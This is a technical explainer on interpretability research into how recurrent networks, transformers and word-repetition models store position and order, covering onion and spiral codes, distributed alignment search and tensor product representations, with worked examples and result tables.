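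On the other side, Page published a "localist manifesto" in 2000 and wrote in 2016 that he stood by all of it. He disputed the claim that recordings from animal brains rule out local codes. One common argument for that claim is that too many neurons respond to each stimulus. This argument is weak because we can infer little about how many stimuli each neuron responds to from how many neurons respond to one stimulus. In the network with letter neurons, an average word drove 14% of the hidden neurons above 0.5, only slightly fewer than the 20% in the network that had learned the small vocabulary and had no letter neurons.

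Later researchers have measured selectivity in many more networks and disagreed about its importance. Some have concluded that highly selective neurons harm a network's performance, others that they are unimportant, and others that they matter for only a few classes. Whether a neuron counts as selective can also depend on the measure. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.9 for all 100 words with a K, 0 for 899 of the other words and 1 for the last one. Its average activation is almost 0.9 higher for words with a K than for the others, which suggests that it is very selective. Bowers and colleagues' measure, which depends on the smallest gap between the two groups' activations, would not count it as selective.

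## Recurrent networks that repeat a sequence

The list-recall networks of Botvinick and Plaut and of Bowers and colleagues had to hold a whole list in their hidden activations. Bowers and colleagues looked for single neurons that stood for letters, which did not settle where such a network stores the item in third place. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, searched the whole hidden state for each position, allowing any mixture of neurons. Their largest networks had a separate part of the state for each position, but their smallest did not, although they did the task almost as well.

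In this repeat task, the network reads one to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols with repeats allowed, and then a special token that signals the start of recall. It must then output the tokens in the same order. During recall, the network receives its own previous output as its next input (autoregressive decoding). The training set had a million sequences, and none of the 5,000 test sequences appeared in it. Memorising would help a network little, since there are about 2 × 10¹³ possible lists of nine tokens.

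Csordás and colleagues trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 hidden neurons. The networks with 48 neurons repeated 95% of the test sequences without a mistake, those with 64 repeated 97%, and the larger ones repeated almost all of them. A network has no access to the input sequence once recall begins, so its hidden activations at that moment must contain all the information it needs. All the tests examine these activations.

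### How the network stores a token

The networks use gated recurrent units (GRUs), which let each neuron keep part of its old activation. At step t, the network calculates two numbers for each neuron. One is a candidate activation uₜ between −1 and 1, and the other is an update gate zₜ between 0 and 1. The new activation is

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜuₜ.

When the gate is 0, the neuron keeps its old activation, and when the gate is 1, it takes the candidate. A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much the previous hidden activations influence the candidate. The network calculates both gates from the current token and the previous hidden activations. The weights are the same at every step, but the hidden activations change, so a gate can be close to 1 at step 3 and close to 0 at step 4.

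The table shows how much each of three candidates contributes to a neuron's final activation under three made-up gate schedules.

| Update gate at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Contribution of candidates 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 |
| 0.96, 0.28, 0.10 | 0.62, 0.25, 0.10 |

The neuron in the first row keeps only what it took in at step 2. A constant gate gives the latest token the largest share, while gates that close gradually can give the earliest token the largest share. The trained networks use schedules like the first and the third.

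### Distributed alignment search

Swapping the activations of single neurons between two runs can find input positions only if they line up with individual neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns which directions in activation space to swap.

In the rotated version of the four-position copying network, swapping one neuron disturbed every output, while swapping along the right direction changed only position 1. In a trained network, the researcher doesn't know the right directions in advance. The method therefore keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the hidden state that makes swaps of the rotated coordinates produce the predicted outputs as often as possible. Geiger and colleagues tried this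 on ReLU networks that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects were of the same type, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Up to 100% of swaps along learned directions had the predicted effect, compared with at most 73% for swaps of groups of neurons and 50% for guessing.

Csordás and colleagues added a learned assignment of dimensions to positions. After the rotation, the state of a 64-neuron network has 64 new coordinates, each a mixture of neurons, and the assignment gives each coordinate to one position or to none. Unassigned coordinates can hold other information, such as the length of the list. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) points out that the original method needs a manual search for the right number of dimensions. That search would be awkward here because positions may need different numbers of dimensions. Every list has a first token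 but only about one in nine has a ninth, so a network might use more dimensions for the first.

To test an alignment, the researcher picks some positions at random, say 1 and 3, and constructs two inputs. The base input has the desired tokens everywhere except at those positions, and the source input has them only at those positions.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
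| Base | K | D | M | C |
| Source | B | R | A | T |
| Expected output after the swap | B | D | A | C |

The network reads both inputs. The researcher rotates the two final states, copies the coordinates assigned to positions 1 and 3 from the source into the base, undoes the rotation and lets the network recall the list. It should output B, D, A, C, which matches neither input. The swap counts as a success only if the whole output is right, so a score near zero does not mean that every token was wrong.

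### Results by size

| Hidden neurons | Repeats the list | Swaps of single positions | Swaps of neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In networks with 512 neurons or more, each position has its own linear subspace, which the network uses to recall the token at that position. In networks with 64 or fewer, the search found no such subspaces. The paper's introduction includes the 128-neuron networks among those with position-specific subspaces, but a score of 0.01 doesn't support that.

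The last column tests whether the networks store neighbouring tokens together. If they do, the list B, D, A, C is stored as the pairs BD, DA and AC. This suits autoregressive decoding, because a network that has just output D can find the pair that starts with D and output its second token. Pairs alone are not enough when a token repeats, because in the list B, D, B, A, for example, the token B starts both BD and BA. About 74% of random nine-token lists contain at least one repeat, and the networks recall those too, so they must have another mechanism as well.

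Each token in the middle of a list belongs to two pairs. To change the token at position 3, the researcher must swap the pair for positions 2 and 3 and the pair for positions 3 and 4, using a source with the same tokens as the base at positions 2 and 4. A network that stored every position separately would also pass this test, so the scores of 1.00 at the two largest sizes are not evidence that the network stores pairs. The only evidence for that comes from the results at 128 and 256 neurons.

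Even there, the two columns are not quite comparable, because Csordás and colleagues changed only one token at a time when they swapped pairs, but about half of the list when they swapped single positions. If each single-position swap worked 60% of the time, independently of the others, three swaps would all work only 22% of the time. The stricter single-position test may therefore explain part of the gap between 0.18 and 0.97 at 256 neurons. The networks with 48 and 64 neurons also failed the easier pair test.

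### A network where the search succeeds

A score of 0.00 could also mean that the search doesn't work in small networks, perhaps because gradient descent has trouble finding the right rotation when each position has only a few dimensions. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a positive control. They trained GRUs of the same sizes on the same task, but gave them a meaningless padding token at each step of recall instead of their previous output, and then ran the same search.

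| Hidden neurons | Single positions, with feedback | Single positions, without | Pairs, with feedback | Pairs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

At 128 neurons, the search for single positions succeeded every time in the networks without feedback and almost never in those with it. Both kinds of network have the same number of neurons and store the same lists, so the search can evidently find nine subspaces in a state of this size. At 64 neurons, the search in networks without feedback worked for pairs but only partly for single positions, with a score of 0.37 that varied a lot between runs. These results make it much less likely that the method caused the failures in networks with feedback.

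The control doesn't extend to 48 neurons. Csordás and colleagues claim in their appendix that the search for pairs succeeded at all sizes, but it scored only 0.18 in these networks, the smallest they tested. These networks also hadn't fully learned the task, since they reportedly repeated 88% of the lists on average, with large differences between the five runs. The null result at 48 neurons therefore depends on the similarity to the 64-neuron networks and on the evidence for a different code.

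A search can also succeed on an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues ran theirs on untrained networks with 16 input numbers. It stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small, but rose above chance when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because a huge random layer contains many directions that fit by accident. The contrast between the two kinds of network at 128 neurons is evidence that the repeat-task scores don't rise with size for the same reason, since the search had equally many directions to choose from in both.

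### Position as magnitude

The update gates gave the clue to how the small networks work. In a 64-neuron network, all the neurons' gates start open and close gradually, more or less together, as the list goes on, so each token enters the hidden state more weakly than the one before it.

Csordás and colleagues concluded that these networks use what they call an onion representation. Each token has the same pattern of activations over the hidden neurons wherever it occurs. The network multiplies each token's pattern by a scale that shrinks with position, and adds up the results. To show that such a code can work, they built a simplified network with scales fixed at 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. It learned only the tokens' patterns and the output layer, and all five trained versions repeated the test sequences perfectly.

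Suppose there are two hidden neurons, and the token A has the pattern (0.6, 0.8) and K has (0.8, −0.6). After the list A, K, the state is

1 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.4 × (0.8, −0.6) = (0.92, 0.56).

To recall the list, the network compares the state with each token's pattern by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. It outputs the token with the highest total, receives that token as its next input and subtracts the token's pattern from the state at the current scale.

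| | State | Match with A | Match with K | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of recall | 0.92, 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.4 | A |
| After removing 1 × A | 0.32, −0.24 | 0 | 0.4 | K |
| After removing 0.4 × K | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The name refers to this peeling off of layers. The scaling also preserves order, since K followed by A gives a different state, (1.04, −0.28). Repeated tokens work too, since the list A, A gives 1.4 times A's pattern, and removing the first A leaves 0.4 times the pattern.

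The scales have to shrink fast enough for the first remaining token to dominate. With a factor of 0.4, the later tokens can add up to at most 0.67 times its size, even if they all point the same way. With a factor of 0.6, they could add up to almost 1.5 times its size and outweigh it.

A fast decay gives the last tokens a very small scale. In the simplified network, the ninth token's scale is 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. Csordás and colleagues found that their GRUs learned onion codes easily even in bf16, a 16-bit number format whose values near 1 are at least 0.004 apart. They suggest that the network may spread the information over several redundant neurons. It is unknown how many tokens such a code can hold.

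The example also shows why no rotation can separate the positions. Along any direction in the state space, if replacing K with A at position 1 changes the measurement by 1, the same replacement changes it by 0.4 at position 2 and by 0.16 at position 3. Any direction that responds to position 2 therefore responds 2.5 times as strongly to position 1. Single neurons are also directions, so their response profiles all have the same shape. Over nine positions, that shape has an inverse participation ratio of 0.72, compared with an average of 0.27 for random profiles, but its peak is always at position 1.

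Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion code to a lack of space. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations (they give the number as 300), and that many directions are hard to keep apart in 64 dimensions. An onion code needs only 30 directions. But the 64-neuron networks without feedback repeated the lists perfectly and stored them in linear subspaces, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation. Autoregressive feedback also matters, because an onion code would be of little use if feedback didn't supply the token that the network has to subtract next.

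### Replacing one layer

To test the onion hypothesis, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace the token at a chosen position by adding a vector to the final state. They learned a pattern e for each of the 30 tokens, along with a scale for each position j:

h′ = h + sⱼ(e_new − e_old), where sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b.

In the two-neuron example, changing A, K into A, A means adding 0.4 times the difference between A's pattern and K's, which is (−0.08, 0.56). The result is (0.84, 1.12), exactly the state for A, A.

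| Hidden neurons | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 64 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| 128 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 256 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 512 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1,024 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

In networks with 48 or 64 neurons, the onion intervention usually produced the predicted list, although both searches for subspaces had failed. When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, which kept the scale from decaying, accuracy dropped to 21%.

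Probes support the same conclusion. For the 64-neuron networks, a linear probe that had to name all the tokens at once recovered 1% of the lists, and a non-linear probe with the same task recovered 4%. A newly trained GRU decoder recovered 98% when it received its own outputs as input, but only 25% when it didn't. A probe that Csordás and colleagues designed to peel off one layer at a time recovered 97%. The final state therefore contains the whole list, and the first two probes failed because they had to read every position at once. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) cites the onion code as an example of information that linear methods can't reach. It proposes a new kind of sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. The new version picks out directions one after another, each time working on what is left.

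The formula for the scale is more flexible than the simple onion picture. The parameters g, γ, β and b each have a separate value for every neuron, so some neurons can fade faster than others. A token's pattern can therefore change direction as well as shrink from one position to the next. An accuracy of 0.87 shows that a scheme of this general kind describes the small networks well, but it doesn't show that the direction stays exactly the same. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) found a systematic rotation in a network that repeats words.

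This flexibility probably also explains the most puzzling result in the table, that the onion intervention works in the largest networks even though the swaps showed that each position there has its own subspace. With 1,024 neurons and feedback, the swaps scored 1.00 and the onion intervention 0.94. Csordás and colleagues think this happens because the neurons' gates in the large networks also start open and close in order. The formula can't describe a gate that shuts abruptly, but it can approximate one by combining many neurons that fade at different speeds.

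A successful onion intervention therefore doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code. For the small networks, the case for an onion code depends on the gates, the probes and the failure of the other two accounts. The onion intervention reached only 0.41 in the 64-neuron networks without feedback, which store pairs in linear subspaces, so it doesn't succeed on every network.

That would be different if the researchers had allowed any non-linear transformation of the hidden state. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible transformation can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they got perfect scores on a language task using language models with random weights. The onion intervention is much more restricted because it can only add a learned pattern, scaled by a simple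 formula.

The result has become a standard example in the debate over the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form of this hypothesis is that networks represent all features as directions in their hidden activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the onion code among the counterexamples to this form. The result does not contradict the weaker form, that networks represent some features this way, and the larger networks in the same study are examples of it.

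Csordás and colleagues studied the onion code only in GRUs, though they suspect that other gated recurrent networks could learn it. The code suits a list that the network recalls from one end to the other, but it would work poorly for a task in which the network had to recall the seventh token straight away.

### Groups of neurons in the large network

In a 1,024-neuron network, by contrast, each neuron's gate starts open and then shuts sharply, at a position that varies from neuron to neuron. A neuron whose gate shuts after step 3 keeps its activation from then on, like the neuron in the first row of the table of gate schedules. Csordás and colleagues describe the result as a separate subspace for each position, aligned with the neuron axes. They also say that the gates behave the same way for all inputs.

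This representation is localised, since a researcher could list the neurons that close at each position, but it does not use just one neuron per position. If the neurons were divided equally among nine positions, each position would get about 114. Using one neuron per position would also make this task difficult, because that neuron would need 30 distinguishable levels of activation, one for each token.

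The plots show when a neuron stops changing, but this doesn't fully determine what it stores. If the gate is half open at step 3, the neuron keeps half of its previous activation, which carries some trace of the earlier tokens. Even when the gate is fully open, the candidate activation can depend on the earlier hidden state. So if two neurons' gates close at the same step, one neuron might store the third token and the other a combination of the second and third.

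The perfect score for swaps at 1,024 neurons rules out much of this mixing, but it doesn't confirm that the groups of neurons are the right units. The search could rotate the state before dividing it, so the score would be the same even if every subspace cut across the neuron axes. A direct test would skip the rotation. It would take the neurons whose gates close after step 3, copy their activations from one run into another, and check whether only the third output token changes.

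## Networks that repeat words or copy digits

The onion code, in which a token's pattern keeps its direction and shrinks with position, appeared in networks that repeated random tokens. Each sound in an English word depends heavily on the ones before it, so a network might store these sounds differently. Momeni and colleagues tested for the code in a network that repeats English words and concluded that position changes the direction of each sound's pattern as well as its size.

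In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025), Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues trained this network on the 30,000 most frequent English words. Each word is a sequence of phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. An encoder reads one phoneme per step, and a decoder starts from the encoder's final state and outputs the phonemes in the same order. As in the repeat task with feedback, the decoder receives its own previous output at each step.

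The encoder and the decoder each have 128 hidden long short-term memory (LSTM) neurons. Each LSTM neuron has two numbers, a cell value and an output. The neuron carries the cell value from step to step, using gates that work much like those of a GRU. The output depends on the cell value and is the only one of the two numbers that other neurons receive.

The network correctly repeated every word in its training set and 97.25% of 400 pseudowords, such as "quab", which follow English sound patterns but are not words. It must therefore be able to store phonemes in order without recognising the word.

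### Removing single neurons

Dager and colleagues set the output of one neuron at a time to zero and tested the network on 800 real words and 400 pseudowords. For most neurons, the network still repeated more than 80% of the items correctly. Removing encoder neurons did more damage than removing decoder neurons.

Two neurons had much larger effects. Without neuron 49, the network failed on up to 80% of the items, usually because it ended the word too early. It stopped between the fourth and eighth phoneme, so "fishing" lost its last two phonemes and "framework" lost only its last. Without neuron 31, it produced some wrong phonemes and put others in the wrong order, typically by swapping vowels.

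Removing neuron 49 caused errors mostly late in the word, because the network stopped at varying points and lost everything after them. If the neuron stood for the fifth phoneme, removing it should damage that phoneme and spare the sixth. The neuron more likely helps to signal whether the word is over. Dager and colleagues trained ten more networks from different random starting weights, and in each one the most damaging neuron to remove had the same effect. Only two to four neurons per network raised the error rate above 20% when removed, and almost all of them were in the encoder.

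These results don't rule out weaker links between neurons and positions. Dager and colleagues plotted errors against relative position, from the start of the word to its end. The third phoneme is at the end of a three-phoneme word but a quarter of the way through a nine-phoneme word, so errors specific to the third phoneme would be spread along the plot. Counting errors at each absolute position for each removed neuron would be a better test.

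The effect of removing a neuron also depends on whether the researcher removes its cell value or its output. Momeni and colleagues later edited the final encoder state and found that changing only the cell values worked almost as well as changing both, while changing only the outputs never worked. Setting an encoder neuron's output to zero may therefore leave its stored content intact. The decoder ablations are more informative about storage, because setting a decoder neuron's output to zero stops its cell value from affecting the rest of the network. If only one neuron stored the third phoneme, removing it from the decoder should ruin almost every word. These ablations had small effects, which suggests that the network stores each phoneme across several neurons.

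### Subtracting one state from the next

Momeni and colleagues isolated what each phoneme adds by recording the encoder's state after that phoneme and subtracting the state one step earlier. The state consists of 256 numbers, the outputs and cell values of all 128 neurons. For "plant", subtracting the state after P and L from the state after P, L and A gives the contribution of A in third place.

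The contributions were largest at the first position and shrank through the word. In three untrained networks with the same architecture, they stayed about the same size, so the decline came from training. Contributions from two consonants, or from two vowels, tended to point in similar directions, while those from a consonant and a vowel were nearly at right angles.

So far this agrees with the onion code, but a phoneme kept its direction only at nearby positions. As the distance between two positions grew, the phoneme's directions at those positions became less similar, until they were almost at right angles.

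Subtraction doesn't isolate a phoneme perfectly, because the network also changes the values it already holds. Suppose a cell value is 8, and at the next step the neuron keeps half of it and adds 3 for the new phoneme. The value is now 7, so the difference is −1, although the phoneme contributed 3. Some of the change in direction could come from this forgetting or from the influence of neighbouring phonemes. Momeni and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements can't separate a rotation from the influence of context, and they used interventions to decide between the two.

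### The spiral code

As in the onion test on the repeat task, the interventions replace one phoneme by adding a vector to the encoder's final state z:

z′ = z + φ(p) ⊙ (x_new − x_old).

Here x_old and x_new are vectors for the old and new phonemes, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The multipliers φ(p) depend only on the position p, and each hypothesis about the code gives a different formula for them.

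In the spiral code, the formula is

φ(p) = R(p)s(p), where s(p) = gγᵖ + b.

The decay s(p) has separate values of g, γ and b for each of the 256 entries. Since γ is between 0 and 1 and g is positive, every entry of s(p) falls towards its baseline b. The rotation R(p) groups the entries into 128 pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to p, at a rate that can differ between pairs. The onion formula has no rotation but adds a term that changes linearly with position.

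The table shows a made-up example with one pair of entries. The multipliers start at (1, 1), then halve and turn by 90 degrees at each position. The baseline is zero.

| Position | Multipliers | Phoneme with vector (0.6, 0.8) | Phoneme with vector (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.3, 0.4 | −0.4, −0.3 |
| 3 | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.15, −0.2 | −0.2, 0.15 |

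Each contribution is half as large as the one before and points in a new direction. The rotation acts on the multipliers, not on the phoneme's own vector, so the contributions of different phonemes can turn by different amounts. From position 1 to position 2, the first phoneme's contribution turns by 74 degrees and the second's by 106.

A spiral code doesn't assign neurons to positions either, since both entries in the example change at every position. But it allows more variety than the simplest onion code, in which every neuron responds most strongly to position 1. If the pair turned by 45 degrees per position instead of 90, the multipliers at position 2 would be 0 and 0.71, so the first entry would not respond to that position.

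### Comparing the codes

For the test, Momeni and colleagues paired real words with pseudowords made by replacing one phoneme at random, such as "plant" and "plint". They used only pairs that the network could repeat correctly before any edit. They then edited the state for one member of each pair and counted a success only if the decoder produced the other member exactly.

They compared the onion and spiral formulas with distributed alignment search, which looked for a subspace either for each position or for each pair of neighbouring positions.

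| Word the edit should produce | Subspaces, single positions | Subspaces, neighbouring pairs | Onion | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoword | 0.000 | 0.173 | 0.631 | 0.723 |
| Real word | 0.102 | 0.227 | 0.901 | 0.927 |

The spiral code did best in both directions. On pseudowords, the spiral and onion codes were about equally accurate for the first few positions, but the onion code became much worse from the fourth position on. This makes sense because a decaying scale gives late positions almost the same multipliers, while a rotation still keeps them distinct.

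Edits towards real words probably succeed more often because the decoder can turn a slightly wrong state into the nearest word it has learned. When both words in the pair were real, the spiral and onion formulas scored almost the same (0.996 and 0.994), so the evidence for the spiral code comes mainly from pseudowords. Among these, excluding targets with a three-phoneme sequence that never occurs in the training words raised the spiral formula's accuracy from 0.722 to 0.866.

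The subspace search also did better with real words, scoring 0.568 for single positions and 0.704 for pairs when both words were real. Its score of 0.000 on pseudowords is therefore weaker evidence against separate subspaces than it seems. The search copies content from a third sequence whose other phonemes are random, and a network trained on English may encode such sequences badly. The onion and spiral formulas don't need a third sequence. The search also lacked a positive control here, which the networks without feedback provided in the repeat task.

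To check that the rotation itself caused the improvement, Momeni and colleagues added it to both formulas:

| Formula | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Onion | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Decay only | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The spiral formula's improvement over the onion formula can't come from having more numbers to adjust, since it has 896 and the onion formula has 1,024. Context can't explain the improvement either, because the multipliers depend only on position.

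It is less clear whether the multipliers have to rotate steadily. Momeni and colleagues also tried a formula that mixes two fixed sets of multipliers in proportions fitted separately for each position. It scored 0.723, against 0.729 for the spiral formula in the same comparison, and has fewer numbers to adjust. Using eight sets raised the score to 0.780. These results support the claim that the direction of the multipliers changes with position, but they don't show that it rotates at a constant speed. When plotted, the multipliers in the eight-set version do turn, although the formula doesn't require them to.

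The scores also depend on how the phoneme vectors are initialised. Starting from the network's own input vectors, instead of the average contribution of each phoneme, raised the spiral formula's accuracy from 0.72 to 0.81. This gain is about as large as the spiral formula's advantage over the onion formula, though the main comparison used the same starting vectors for both.

These results all come from a single trained network. Momeni and colleagues say that networks of other sizes or types may learn something different, and suggest testing whether the angle between positions approaches 90 degrees as networks grow. If it did, the spiral would become a code with a separate direction for each position, as in the largest networks in the repeat task.

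They also analysed recordings from 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of people listening to sentences, and found that the change in response from one phoneme to the next shrank over the course of a word. The recordings had too few repetitions of each phoneme to test for a rotation.

### Tensor product representations

The onion and spiral codes belong to a larger family, tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described in 1990. In these representations, every item and every position has a vector. To place an item in a position, one multiplies each entry of the item's vector by each entry of the position's vector. The sum of these products represents the list.

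Suppose the letter A has the vector (1, 2) and K has the vector (3, 1). The table gives the representation of the list A, K for two choices of position vectors.

| | Positions (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Positions (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| A in first place | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| K in second place | 0, 3, 0, 1 | 3, −3, 1, −1 |
| Sum | 1, 3, 2, 1 | 4, −2, 3, 1 |

With the first choice, the first and third numbers hold A, and the second and fourth hold K. If each number were a hidden neuron, two neurons would stand for each position. With the second choice, every number depends on both letters, but the list is just as easy to recover. Adding the numbers within each half and dividing by two gives the first letter, (1, 2). Subtracting instead of adding gives the second letter, (3, 1).

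This kind of recovery is exact whenever the position vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The position vectors in the simplest onion code are not linearly independent, because each is a single number, such as 1 or 0.4. The code is still a tensor product representation, but no linear readout can separate the positions.

### Fitting position schemes to networks

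*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) tested whether trained networks use such codes even when nobody has built them in. The main networks were GRUs with 60 hidden neurons that read lists of one to six digits. Some had to copy the list, and others had to reverse it, sort it, or interleave it by taking digits alternately from its left and right ends.

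The method starts with a guess about what counts as a position. A network might count from the left, so that the 2 in the list 5, 2, 4, 7 is second, or from the right, so that it is third from last. It might also use both, so that second place in a list of four has a different vector from second place in a list of six. Other schemes included identifying a digit's position by its two neighbours and ignoring order by giving every digit the same position vector.

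For each scheme, McCoy and colleagues learned item vectors, position vectors and a final linear transformation that brought the sum as close as possible to the encoder's final state. They gave the result to the decoder in place of the real state. The score is the share of test lists for which the decoder, without further training, produced exactly the right output. The table gives averages over five networks per task.

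| Task | From the left | From the right | Both | Neighbours | No order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The best-fitting schemes follow the order in which the network must produce its output. A network that copies starts from the left end, and one that reverses starts from the right. Interleaving uses both ends, so neither one-sided scheme fits it. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, so a sum without positions fits almost as well as the other schemes.

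Changing the decoder affected the result more than changing the encoder. Networks whose decoder produced the list by splitting it into a tree fitted a scheme based on positions in that tree, with a score of 0.96 when the encoder had the same structure. No scheme fitted the networks that both read and wrote the list in two directions at once. Their best score for copying was 0.18, although they were also worse at the task, with an accuracy of 0.83.

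One of the control experiments can distinguish an onion code from separate subspaces. McCoy and colleagues varied the number of entries in the position vectors for the networks that reverse lists:

| Entries in each position vector | Entries in each item vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.99 |

With one entry in each position vector, a position can only change the size of an item's pattern, as in the simplest onion code, and the fit failed almost completely. A good fit needed six entries, the smallest number that allows six linearly independent position vectors. The item vectors did not limit the fit, since ten entries are enough for ten digits. These networks evidently kept the positions separate, even though they were about as small as the networks that learned an onion code in the repeat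 task. A likely reason is that their decoders did not receive the feedback that makes an onion code useful.

### Letters, edits and new combinations

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 26 letters and more kinds of network, and extended the method to large language models. The small networks included GRUs, feed-forward networks and two kinds of transformer, all with a hidden size of 64. For each kind, they trained ten networks to copy lists, ten to reverse them and ten to interleave them.

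The scheme that counts from both ends scored above 0.99 on average in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task. The exception was a transformer that compressed the whole list into one vector before reversing it, where the scheme scored 0.973. Counting from the left generally worked better than counting from the right for copying, but worse for reversing. The neighbour scheme always did worse than counting from both ends, even though it has 729 adjustable position vectors compared with 21, so a good fit depends on more than the number of vectors.

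McCoy and colleagues also used the fitted vectors to edit lists. To change the third letter from Z to U, they subtracted the product for Z in third place from the network's state and added the product for U in third place. They tested this on all the small networks that store a list in a single vector, and the decoder almost always produced the edited list. The decoder in those networks therefore uses the structure that the fit describes. The edit changes every number in the state, not just one neuron's activation.

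Another test left out certain combinations of letter and position, such as C in third place, when fitting the vectors. If a network had an unrelated pattern for each combination, the fitted vectors would give no clue to the missing ones. Someone who knew which letters were missing could only guess where each one went, and with three missing letters would be right one time in six. When larger numbers of combinations were missing, the fitted vectors did far better than such guessing in every case except the interleaving transformers. The networks therefore reuse the same letter and position information across combinations, which makes the code more systematic than a collection of separate neurons for K in first place, K in third place and so on.

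### Why a good fit does not identify neurons

The scores are weaker evidence of which code a network uses than they may seem. A network that counts only from the left would also fit the scheme that counts from both ends, because the extra position vectors could be duplicates. McCoy and colleagues point this out and say they aimed to find any tensor product representation that fits, not the simplest one. For the same reason, the GRUs trained on letters could be using separate subspaces or something closer to an onion code. These GRUs have 64 neurons and receive their own outputs, and the repeat task produced onion codes under those conditions.

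A good fit also doesn't show whether single neurons line up with positions, because the final linear transformation can mix the entries in any way. When McCoy and colleagues removed this transformation in the 2018 study, the score for the reversing networks never rose above 0.001. Without the transformation, however, the neurons have to appear in exactly the order in which the method lists the products. Even a perfectly aligned network would fail if its neurons were in a different order, so the low scores don't rule out aligned neurons. A version that allowed reordering but no mixing would test alignment more directly.

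The feed-forward networks are the most promising place to look for neurons that stand for single positions, because each letter enters through its own set of ten input numbers. A neuron can therefore have large weights from one position and none from the others. The fit also limits what the neurons can be doing. In a tensor product representation that counts from both ends, changing the first letter of a six-letter list has the same effect on a neuron whatever the other five letters are. A ReLU neuron behaves this way if it responds to only one position, or if it mixes positions but never switches off. If it mixes positions and sometimes switches off, the effect of one letter can depend on the others, and a two-impulse test would show a non-zero interaction. Since the decoder tolerates small errors, a score above 0.99 doesn't exclude such neurons, but it suggests that they have little effect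 on the output.

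## A recurrent network that finds the second-largest number

Networks that copy or reverse a list must store the content of every position. A network that outputs only the position of the second-largest number can discard most of the list, but because its answer is a position, it could plausibly use one hidden neuron per position. ARC's AlgZoo includes a family of recurrent networks trained on this task, and ARC has found approximate formulas for five neurons in one of them. With these formulas, one can check whether the impulse test would have described the neurons correctly.

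### The two smallest networks

ARC counts both positions and neurons from 0. A network with d hidden neurons reads n numbers, x₀ to xₙ₋₁, one per step. Its hidden activations h start at zero and change according to

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(Whₜ + uxₜ),

where u holds one input weight for each neuron and W holds the weights between hidden neurons. After the last number, the network multiplies the hidden activations by a matrix of output weights, V, to get a score for each position:

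scores = Vhₙ.

The position with the highest score is the network's answer. The network has no biases, so it has d + d² + nd weights.

The smallest network has two neurons and 10 weights. It reads two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a version by hand that always finds it. The plus neuron has an input weight of 1, and the minus neuron has an input weight of −1. Each neuron also receives its own previous activation with a weight of −1 and the other neuron's with a weight of 1. After both steps, the plus neuron's activation is ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the minus neuron's is ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for position 0 is the plus neuron's activation minus the minus neuron's, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the score for position 1 is x₀ − x₁.

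The impulse test gives these results for the hand-built network:

| Impulse | Plus neuron | Minus neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at position 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 at position 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 at position 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 at position 1 | 0 | 1 |

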